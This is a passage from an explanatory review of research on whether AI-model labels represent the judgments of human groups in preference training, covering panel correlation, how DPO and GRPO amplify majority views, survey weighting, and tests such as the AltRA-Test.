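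Some of the increase for narrower groups may be sampling noise, because their human averages come from fewer raters. When a group splits evenly on a comment, the average of 15 raters has a variance of about 0.016, compared with 0.005 for 54 raters. The same problem affects the slightly higher error for non-binary people in the toxicity test. Sampling noise is a weaker explanation for the racial pattern, because the DICES recruiters aimed for equal numbers in each ethnic group.

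Adding attributes to a group's description did not always make models' estimates of its views less accurate. Several models became more accurate when the target changed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with no more than a high-school education. The researchers suggest that these young men may be well represented in training data.

### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its estimates worse. For example, one comment in the toxicity data called all men trash. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but 89% of the non-binary raters did.

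In the reasoning Amin and colleagues inspected, the models moved from estimating how people would react to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which they call criterion drift. This lowered these models' estimates. The change made Qwen3 8B more accurate, because its average estimate for non-binary people had been 79% when the true average was 63%, but it made Qwen3 32B less accurate, because that model had started slightly too low at 61%. A developer needs human labels to know whether the drift makes a model's estimates better or worse.

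### More answers from the same model

Averaging repeated estimates from one model improved accuracy only slightly, because the estimates hardly varied. Averaging estimates from more people improved accuracy quickly at first, and then the gains levelled off. The researchers attribute this to errors that people share, but their method is also partly responsible. Each comment had only about eight people estimating women's or men's judgments, and the researchers simulated groups of up to ten by resampling them, which cannot average out the errors those people happened to make.

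*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) studies the danger of collecting too many model answers. Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question, but a model playing randomly chosen respondents says yes 60% of the time. A confidence interval based on ten simulated answers is wide and will probably include 40%, but one based on 1,000 is narrow and almost certainly excludes it, so the extra answers make a wrong result look precise.

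The method uses questions that people have already answered. It finds the largest number of simulated answers for which intervals calculated from those answers still include the human average on nearly all of the questions, then converts that number into an equivalent number of people. GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on American opinion questions. All eight models were worth around 20 or fewer when predicting whether school pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly.

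The figure of 58 is compatible with the three to five labels in the toxicity study. Huang and colleagues estimated the average opinion of the whole American population, not of one group, and used deliberately wide intervals, which allow more simulated answers before the interval misses the human average. Both results depend on the questions, so they may not hold for other questions.

### Whether several models make a diverse panel

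A developer might hope to escape one model's errors by combining models from different companies. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. The variance of an average of *k* judges is *V*[1 + (*k* − 1)*γ*]/*k*, while *n* independent judges would have a variance of *V*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples:

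$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *φ̄* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 language-inference items, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had given labels, and a model's answer counted as an error when it differed from their most common label.

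The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx2.18$$

independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar models the developer adds. The first five models already provided 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

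Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between models was only 0.047 higher within a family than across families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different companies. Changing the prompt or temperature made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

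For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. They were worth fewer than ten because people also tend to make errors on the same difficult items. By the same formula, nine people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 independent judges. That range is a fairer standard for the models than nine independent judges, and the models reach roughly half of it, at 2.2 to 2.5 across three datasets.

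A panel can still be useful when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations outperformed every one of its members, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a family helped more than adding a prompt. In Kohli's study, the majority vote was about as accurate as the best single model on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%), and the best model clearly beat the panel on the other two datasets.

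### Panels on contested items

These calculations count any label that differs from the majority's as an error. That makes sense when an item has a correct answer, but on a contested item the minority is not mistaken. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) therefore compared a panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels. They asked how many randomly drawn human labels would, on average, match that distribution as closely as the panel did.

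The panel had 32 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On three language-inference datasets, the whole panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

The researchers also used 1,000 comments, each judged by at least 50 people for toxicity, which is closer to a question of values. On these comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 human labels. One can calculate from the paper's figures that guessing an even split between "toxic" and "not toxic" on every comment would have been worth about 2.4 labels, so the panel represented human disagreement worse than a guess that ignored the comments.

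This seems to conflict with the finding that a single model estimate is worth three to five labels, but the difference may be due to what the studies asked for, as well as their different comments and models. Li and colleagues collected each model's own label, and when models lean the same way, nearly all their labels fall on one side. Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, so a single model's answer can show that a group is divided. Similarly, Meister and colleagues had earlier found that the models they tested did best when they wrote out a distribution. For contested items, asking one good model for a percentage looks more promising than counting labels from many models.

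Choosing the models in a panel carefully can help more than adding models. On the toxicity comments, the five most accurate models were together worth 1.2 human labels. Replacing two of them with less accurate models that made different errors raised this to 1.5, the same as all 32 models together. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same comments, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

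None of this directly measures how independent models are when they choose between a religious and a secular answer to the grieving woman. Kohli tested the nine models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found that they were worth 1.99 independent judges, but each pair had an agreed better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models share a lean towards secular and self-expression answers, which gives some reason to expect that their judgments would overlap on questions of value too.

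### Accuracy and participation

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 70% of a religious community would choose the religious answer for the grieving woman. Members of that community could still object that nobody asked them. If someone had, they might have explained that the prayer in the religious answer belongs to another tradition, or that they would want a visit from a neighbour more than any advice. They might also have changed their minds after discussing it. When a developer relies on an estimate of how members would choose between two answers, they have no chance to reject both, and the decision stays with the developer.

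Amin and colleagues accept much of this. They claim only that models can sometimes estimate a group's average better than a few people can, and say that high-stakes decisions and questions of value may require the people affected to take part directly. They would use models to estimate the averages of broad groups, rely on people where context or legitimacy matters, and have people check the models regularly. They also warn that a model can consistently give the same wrong estimate, which would reinforce a single mistaken picture of a group.

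Under this reply, someone must still decide which questions are about values, and how to comfort a mourner is plausibly one of them. But ordinary paid labelling is a weak form of participation. OpenAI trained its contractors to agree with its researchers about summaries, so the contractors had little say in what counted as a good one. Replacing a few such labels with a model's estimate takes less influence away from people than replacing a public vote on principles like the one in Collective Constitutional AI.

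Even a developer who cares only about accuracy has to keep collecting human labels. The 42% estimate for the comment about men came with a plausible argument, but the non-binary raters' own judgments showed that the estimate was wrong.

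## What remains after a model is trained on the labels

A gap between AI labels and human labels affects users only if it carries over into the trained model. Few studies have trained models on labels from different sources or groups and measured the result, and those studies found modest effects. The mathematics of preference training suggests that some gaps will almost vanish in the trained model, while others will grow.

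### Human and GPT labels compared after training

Jian and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They extended their study of 59 countries by training five open-weight models on two preference datasets. The first was HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022, and the second was a cleaned version of it with labels from a GPT model. The trained models then answered World Values Survey questions as members of various groups, and the researchers scored the answers as before (1 − JSD, averaged over countries).

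The study used two training methods, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (16 here), and training favours those that score above the group's average. A reward model gives the scores, so the labels affect the trained model only indirectly.

| Model | Before training | DPO, human labels | DPO, GPT labels | GRPO, human labels | GRPO, GPT labels |
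|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | not listed | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.597 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3 8B | not listed | 0.734 | 0.717 | 0.545 | 0.536 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.627 | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.538 | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.539 | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.520 |

Human labels gave higher accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The average advantage was only 0.005, because the one loss (0.031) was larger than any of the wins. With DPO, human labels gave higher accuracy for all five models, by 0.011 on average, while the average difference with GRPO was close to zero.

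The advantage was less consistent on a second survey, the International Social Survey Programme, which covered 20 countries, more than half of them in Europe. Human labels did better in six comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three, and the average difference was about 0.002.

Training changed accuracy more than the source of the labels did. All 12 trained versions of Mistral and Qwen matched people less well than before training, by an average of 0.038 with human labels and 0.047 with GPT labels. For Llama 2, accuracy differed by about 0.2 between DPO and GRPO. Neither label source reliably made accuracy more even across countries. The coefficient of variation was lower with human labels in seven of the ten comparisons, but accuracy was more even than before training in only two of the 12 Mistral and Qwen versions.

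The two datasets may differ in more than their labels, since one is a cleaned version of the other. Neither dataset was collected to represent the 59 countries. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that these human labels did slightly less damage than these GPT labels, but it can't show what effect labels from Jordanians or Iraqis would have had.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used their ratings of gender-related answers to test whether labels from different groups produce different models. For each of three contrasts, they took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each set. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness.

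Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were 3.4 points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. The effects were specific to the quality participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

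Differences between groups can therefore survive training, even though the raters within each group agreed only modestly. Their direction is easy to misread, though. Models trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants scored lower than those trained on ratings from liberal and White participants, although the conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness. This may be because raters who find most answers emotionally aware give the model less contrast to learn from.

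GPT-4o mini judged the model trained on Black participants' labels to be the worse one, using the researchers' definition of emotional awareness. Human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but no one asked members of the groups to rate the trained models. The result therefore does not show that Black participants wanted less emotionally aware answers, or that they would have judged their model to be worse.

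The effects could also be due to chance. They were consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on the same sets of ratings, so any chance difference between those sets could have affected every model. Training models on two random halves of one group's ratings would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling the roughly three toxicity ratings each answer received. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untrained models.

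| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, which the researchers take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. Some of the advantage may come from having more data. There were 5,475 individual ratings, but combining them leaves one label for each of 1,761 answers, and requiring full agreement leaves about 260.

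Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both methods produce one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did. But averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 2, 3 and 4 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. Majority voting may therefore have done worse because it suits a five-point scale poorly. If three raters choose three different points, there is no majority, and the researchers broke these ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater.

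Coarser labels also made training less effective. Keeping the five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than converting the ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropping the neutral ones.

None of these figures measures whether the trained models represent the people who disagreed. Most people want less toxicity, so more detailed ratings help train a model toward a widely shared goal. There is no widely accepted way to answer the grieving woman's question. A developer could keep every label on it and still end up with a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer.

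### How a 60–40 split becomes a uniform answer

The derivation of DPO showed that training can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers when the penalty weight *β* is small. How far this goes also depends on the starting model. If *p* is the share of labels favouring the secular answer to the grieving woman and *s* is the starting model's probability of giving it, the ideal trained model's odds of giving it are

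$$\frac{s}{1-s}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A *β* of 0.1 raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power. The table shows how often a model would give the secular answer after training if it gave that answer half the time before.

| Labels favouring the secular answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 31% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% |

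Training can therefore shrink or enlarge an error in the labels, depending mainly on whether people and the labelling model favour the same answer. If people's labels are 60% secular and the model's are 80% secular, the 20-point error almost disappears at a *β* of 0.1, because either set of labels produces a trained model that nearly always gives the secular answer. If the figures are 48% and 52%, the 4-point error grows to 38 points.

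Even with accurate labels and a *β* of 1, training preserves a 60–40 split only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. Zhang and colleagues' coverage figures implied that about 4% of default answers express traditional values. If the starting model gave the religious answer 4% of the time, the trained model would give the secular one 97% of the time. Majority voting skews the model further, because it turns every label on such prompts into "secular". The reward gap that best fits those labels is then infinite, and only the limits of training keep the learned gap finite.

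GRPO can also discard the size of a majority. It converts each answer's reward *r_i* into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages that answer:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If half the answers in a group are secular, half are religious and nothing else affects their rewards, the secular ones get an advantage of +1 and the religious ones −1, whether 51% or 99% of the labels favoured the secular answers. In practice, clarity and length also affect the rewards, so a small reward gap between secular and religious answers has less influence than a large one.

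These calculations describe ideal training, and real training usually stops before it reaches this point. But they suggest why the models Jian and colleagues trained matched surveys less well afterward. A model that concentrates its probability on one answer will match a divided population poorly, whoever supplied the labels. Jian and colleagues used a *β* of 0.1 for DPO and an even weaker penalty for GRPO. The poorer match could have other causes, and confirming this one would require measuring how concentrated the models' answers were before and after training.

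### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models are trained on the labels and then used to train language models, so a bias in one reward model could affect every language model trained with it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) describes a 2024 test of seven open reward models on 493 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. Each reward model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into a distribution over the answers, using the exponential formula that underlies the Bradley–Terry model, and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

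The reward models tended to favour the same groups, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings were most alike for groups defined by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less alike for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). Adding a demographic profile to the prompt did not reliably improve the match.

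The study doesn't establish whether training data explains the similar rankings, because it examined finished reward models that differed in many ways. They included Starling, whose developers used AI feedback, and Beaver, which came from a project on human feedback, so the similarity isn't evidence of a single source of labels. Three of the seven models came from the OpenAssistant project, which may explain some of the similarity.

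The measure could also have produced the pattern. If a reward model gives all the survey options similar scores, its distribution will be nearly flat, and it will seem closest to the groups with the most evenly spread opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this effect in language models. In both studies, the models appeared close to low-income groups. Comparing each reward model with a flat distribution would test this explanation.

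Elle argues that two reward models that rank answers the same way would train a language model to the same result. This claim is too strong when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, because the size of the reward gap then matters as well as its direction, as the 60–40 example shows.

### Where the evidence stops at the labels

Most studies of whose judgments model labels match do not test what happens when a model is trained on those labels. Neither Occhipinti's nor Alipour's team, for example, trained one model on default labels and another on Black labellers' ratings to compare the results. A developer can infer from their work that the data is skewed. Whether users would notice depends on how often the two sets of labels favour different answers, which cannot be worked out from an average gap in agreement.

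Models change most clearly after training on data designed to contain a contrast in values, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues. General comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, such as those in HH-RLHF, may rarely contain one. If so, the human and GPT labellers in Jian and colleagues' experiment had few chances to express different values, and the small difference between their labels is weak evidence of how much they would differ on more contested data.

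### Repeated rounds of training

Developers can also repeatedly train a model on the best of its own answers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. In each round, the current model generates a pool of candidate answers. A reward function makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be selected, and the next model learns to reproduce the distribution of selected answers exactly.

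With a single reward and a large pool, each round multiplies an answer's probability by *e^r* and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Over many rounds, the probability of all but the highest-scoring answers approaches zero. For the 60–40 split, the odds of the secular answer grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. If the model began with an even split, the odds would be about 58 to 1 after ten rounds, the same as after one ideal round of training with a *β* of 0.1.

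Falahati and colleagues show that diversity can survive if the selection alternates at random between two rewards. Suppose that *r*₁ represents people who prefer secular answers and applies with probability *q* = 0.6, while *r*₂ represents those who prefer religious ones and applies the rest of the time. With a large pool, the probability of answer *x* changes from *p_t*(*x*) to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\text{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\text{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

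Each reward is divided by its average over the current answers. As religious answers become rarer, the average of *r*₂ falls, so each remaining religious answer gets a bigger boost when *r*₂ applies. This protects the minority's answers in a way that a single pooled reward does not.

The proof depends on several conditions. The starting model must already give both kinds of answer, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The two rewards' sets of near-best answers must not overlap, and each reward must score the other's set clearly lower than its own. The probability of all other answers must fall in every round.

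That last condition can fail if there is an acceptable compromise, such as the bland remark that time heals. When secular and religious answers are split 60–40 and each side's reward strongly favours its own answer, the remark becomes more likely if each side would choose its own answer over it less than two-thirds of the time. The model could then drift towards the remark even though it is neither side's favourite.

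When the conditions hold, the final share of secular answers, *a*, lies within

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\le a\le\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

Here *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure leakage, or how much each reward also boosts the other side's answers. If both are 0.1, the secular share ends up between 56% and 67%. With no leakage, it is exactly 60%. The no-leakage result matches the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise from game theory that here maximises *a^q*(1 − *a*)^(1 − *q*). This compromise is fair only if the weights, *q* and 1 − *q*, are fair. Falahati and colleagues note that *q* can represent the sizes of two groups or a policy choice. If it represents group sizes, a developer who estimates them wrongly will build that error into the model.

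The theory also assumes a large pool of candidates, but preference data often has only two per prompt. Suppose there is no leakage, so the selected answer always suits the reward in use if the pool contains one that does. With two candidates, a religious share of *b* becomes 0.8*b* + 0.2*b*² in the next round. Starting from 40%, it falls to about 7% after ten rounds and eventually to zero, even though religious preferences still guide 40% of the selections. The share falls because many pairs contain two secular answers, so no religious answer is available to select. With four candidates per prompt, the religious share would settle at about 32%.

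## How to design a study that tests representativeness

To show that model labels represent a population, a researcher needs labels from members of that population, model labels for the same items, and a rule, fixed in advance, for how close the two must be. Most existing studies reuse labels collected for another purpose, which limits them to the original labellers and items. Researchers who collect new labels for this purpose can choose both, but they need far more labels than most datasets contain.

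### Choosing and weighting the people

The researcher first writes down the target population (say, adults living in the United States), the groups within it that matter, and whether the labels should match the average judgment, the whole distribution or only the range of viewpoints. These decisions have to come first because any set of labels fits some group best, and a researcher could easily name that group as the target after seeing the results.

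A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, for example by drawing home addresses at random. A quota sample accepts volunteers until it has the right number from each group, such as older women. Quotas are cheaper but guarantee a match only on the traits they cover. For a survey about abortion policy, *Generative Social Choice* (2023) recruited Americans on the survey platform Prolific with quotas for gender and 2020 presidential vote. The sample matched the country on both traits and their combinations, but it had too many people aged 25 to 44.

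Probability samples are also harder to exploit with AI bots. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bots, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month from surveys open to volunteers. Members of Pew's own probability panel have a single account and take fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, so using a bot there would earn about $22 a month.

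If labellers paste the items into a chatbot, the study no longer compares AI labels with human ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific built the tool and funded that study. Both studies concern written answers. Labellers who only choose between answers A and B leave no text to check, so it helps to ask them for a written reason on a few items.

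Even a careful sample will have too many people of some kinds, and weighting corrects for this. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the standard survey formula to labellers. Each member of group *s* gets the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where *P_s* is the group's share of the population, usually from a census, and *S_s* is its share of the sample. Suppose that two groups are equally large in the population, but six of a text's nine labels come from group A and three from group B. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Since B's labels should count twice as much as A's, Eckman and colleagues simply copy each of them once, which makes 12 labels.

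The copies contain no new information. Another of Kish's formulas gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise as a weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{9^2}{6\times0.75^2+3\times1.5^2}=8$$

A researcher who treated the 12 labels as 12 people would overstate the precision of the result.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets, using simulated labellers of two types, one more likely to see offence than the other. They trained a classifier on labels from a balanced pool, skewed pools and a reweighted pool. For offensive language, reweighting brought the classifier's probabilities about as close to the population's shares as the balanced pool did. The skewed pools did worse on this measure but made almost no difference to the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, so a study that checks only the verdicts could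 miss the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, reweighting helped only on the most divisive tweets.

The simulation was a favourable test because the researchers weighted on the trait that caused the disagreement. In practice, nobody knows all such traits. Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who took part resemble those who did not, and it cannot help a group with no labellers.

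Petrova and colleagues used a related method for HUMAINE. They estimated how each age, ethnic and political group shifts the chatbots' scores, then weighted the estimates to match census proportions. The method adds up separate adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics. This requires fewer people than estimating every combination separately, but it would miss a preference found only among, say, older conservatives.

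### Choosing the items and the task

A random sample of the dataset's prompts shows how well the labels match people's judgments overall. Contested items are rare in everyday conversations, so the study also needs a separate set of them, which the researcher can find by collecting a few human labels in a pilot.

The researcher should choose these items before seeing any model labels, because the choice can determine the result, as it may have in Lee and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese ratings.

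The main study also needs fresh human labels, because reusing the pilot labels would make some items look more divisive than they are. Even if 90% of people agree about an item, five pilot labellers will split three to two about 8% of the time.

Researchers can also use an automatic score to spread human labels across different kinds of item. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the researchers group items with similar scores into strata and set the number of human labels for each stratum before seeing any human judgments. If they draw items at random within each stratum and weight the results by stratum size, the overall average stays unbiased even when the scores are poor.

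People and models should do the same task, with the same instructions and the same answer options in randomised order. The mismatch between toxicity and hate speech in Brown and colleagues' study shows why the wording matters. The study should use the same model version, prompt and temperature that the developer will use to produce the actual dataset.

Both should also be able to reject all the candidates. If the grieving woman gets two secular answers, a devout labeller can then choose "neither" and write a sentence about what is missing, which reveals a gap that comparing labels would not.

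### A second human sample and an acceptable margin

The researcher randomly splits the human sample in two, keeping each person's labels together. One half is the reference, and the distance between the halves is the noise floor. A good model should be closer to the reference than the other half is. If the budget allows, recruiting the second sample separately, through another company or in another month, also shows how much the result depends on who happened to take part.

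The most common mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of a match. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of a group prefer the secular answer, while 58 of 100 randomly chosen members do. The 95% confidence interval for the group runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes 50%, so the difference is not significant. But the model's estimate could still be almost 18 points too low. Under this rule, a model would be most likely to pass as representative in the smallest and least informative studies.

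The researcher should set the largest acceptable error, such as 5 points, and accept the model only if the whole confidence interval for its error lies inside that margin. With a 90% interval, a model whose true error equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The right margin depends on how the developer will use the labels. If they will train a model towards the majority's choice, even a small error can change which answer appears to have majority support when opinion is almost evenly split. The study could therefore also require that the labelling model and the population favour the same answer on a minimum share of items.

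Each group needs its own result, and requiring success in every group makes the test much harder to pass. If a good model had a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 groups, and the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 only about 25% of the time. A bad model tested on many groups will probably pass in one or two by luck, so a claim about a single group needs a correction for the number of tests.

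### How many labels the study needs

To detect a difference *d* between two groups, the standard formula for the number of independent labels per group is

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{d^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' shares. The *z* values, 1.96 and 0.84, set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80%. For a 5-point difference near 50%, the result is

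$$n\approx\frac{2.80^2\times0.5}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}570$$

The table compares this with the number of labels needed to show that a model is close to one group. It assumes that shares are near 50%, power is 80% and the model's own figure is known exactly.

| Aim | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of this size between two groups | 1,570 per group | 390 per group |
| Show that a perfectly accurate model is within this margin of a group | 860 | 210 |
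| Show that a model with a true error of 2 points is within this margin | 1,720 | 250 |

For a claim about one item, every label must come from a different person. For a claim about the average over many items, each person can label several, but that person's labels are not independent, since some people are harsher than others. If each person labels *m* items and two labels from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of labels grows by the factor

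$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 items per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The researcher then needs about 3,060 labels per group instead of 1,570, but only 153 people to provide them. The study also needs enough items, because even thousands of labels on ten items reveal little about the rest of a large dataset.

By this standard, most existing datasets can detect only large differences on any one item. A study with a limited budget can still test averages over many items, as long as it doesn't present the results as findings about individual items.

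### Testing whether a model can replace a labeller

A narrower test, which takes fewer labels, is whether a model would do at least as well as one more person from the same pool. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one labeller at a time and compares that person with the model. The model wins if it agrees with the remaining labellers about as well as the omitted labeller does, after an allowance for the model's lower cost. It passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers. The test needs at least three labellers and 50 to 100 items.

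A test that scores a model and each labeller by their agreement with the other labellers favours the majority view. A labeller with a minority view agrees poorly with the others, so a model that follows the majority easily scores higher. The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets.

The AltRA-Test removes this second restriction. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published it in November 2026 as a successor to the earlier test. It works as follows:

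1. Draw items at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels.
3. Make a copy of these three labels and replace one, chosen at random, with the model's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels (*R_h*) and for the mixed ones (*R_m*).

The researchers repeat this several hundred times, a procedure called bootstrapping, which shows how much the result varies by chance. The model passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the repetitions:

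$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)>0$$

This is a non-inferiority test, meaning that the model may be worse than a person by no more than a set margin, here a 10% increase in disagreement. If people agree at 0.20, as they do in DICES, agreement may fall no lower than 0.12 when one label in three is replaced with the model's.

The margin is too wide when people barely agree. Replacing one label in three with a random one cuts agreement by about two thirds. If people agree at 0.20, agreement falls by 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08. If they agree at only 0.05, it falls by 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, so random labels can pass the test. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

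The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets, with each model tested only on the kinds of data it could handle. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with each model's best prompting method. Success depended mostly on the dataset. For example, every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging how persuasive a text was. The test often needed only about 100 items.

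### What pooled results hide

On DICES, four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool of raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, using human labels from one group at a time. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latino raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

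The contrast shows that passing on pooled data does not guarantee passing in each group, but it is weak evidence that these three models misrepresent Latino Americans. All the failures were just below the threshold, and the groups had between 7 and 75 raters each. The passes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because human agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in 8 of the 13 groups, and the researchers used whichever prompting method worked best for each model.

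Passing the test also does not show that a model represents a population. The test measures whether the model preserves the signal that labellers share, and a model can do this by removing their disagreement. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the secular answer on half of the items, and 80% prefer the religious answer on the other half. Human agreement is then 0.36. A model that always chooses the majority's answer raises it to 0.52 and easily passes. If the developer then collected every label from this model, the labels would leave out the 20% minority's answer on every item.

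Omar and colleagues say that the standard test is not meant for representing different perspectives. In their simulations with two groups of labellers, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely did. In 49 of the 71 passes on real data, the model increased agreement. It may have been more careful than the average labeller, or it may have overlooked minority views, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

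In a proposed stricter variant, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This variant needs many more items. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the human labellers passed it only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

Even this variant can accept an unrepresentative model, because it uses only one model label per item. In the example above, a model could always choose the majority's answer on 80% of the items and the minority's answer on the other 20%. Agreement would stay at 0.36, the same as among people, but the model would give the same label every time it labelled a given item. To detect this, the researcher has to obtain the model's label distribution for each item and measure its distance from the human distribution. The AltRA-Test is therefore useful as a quick first check to reject bad labellers before comparing distributions.

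### Correcting a model's total with a few human labels

Sometimes a developer needs only one figure for a whole dataset, such as the share of answers that the public would find harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many model labels with a few human ones to estimate it. The method takes the model's average over all *N* items and subtracts its average error on the *n* items that people also labelled:

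$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j)$$

Here *f* is the model's label and *y* is the human label, where 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "harmless". Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

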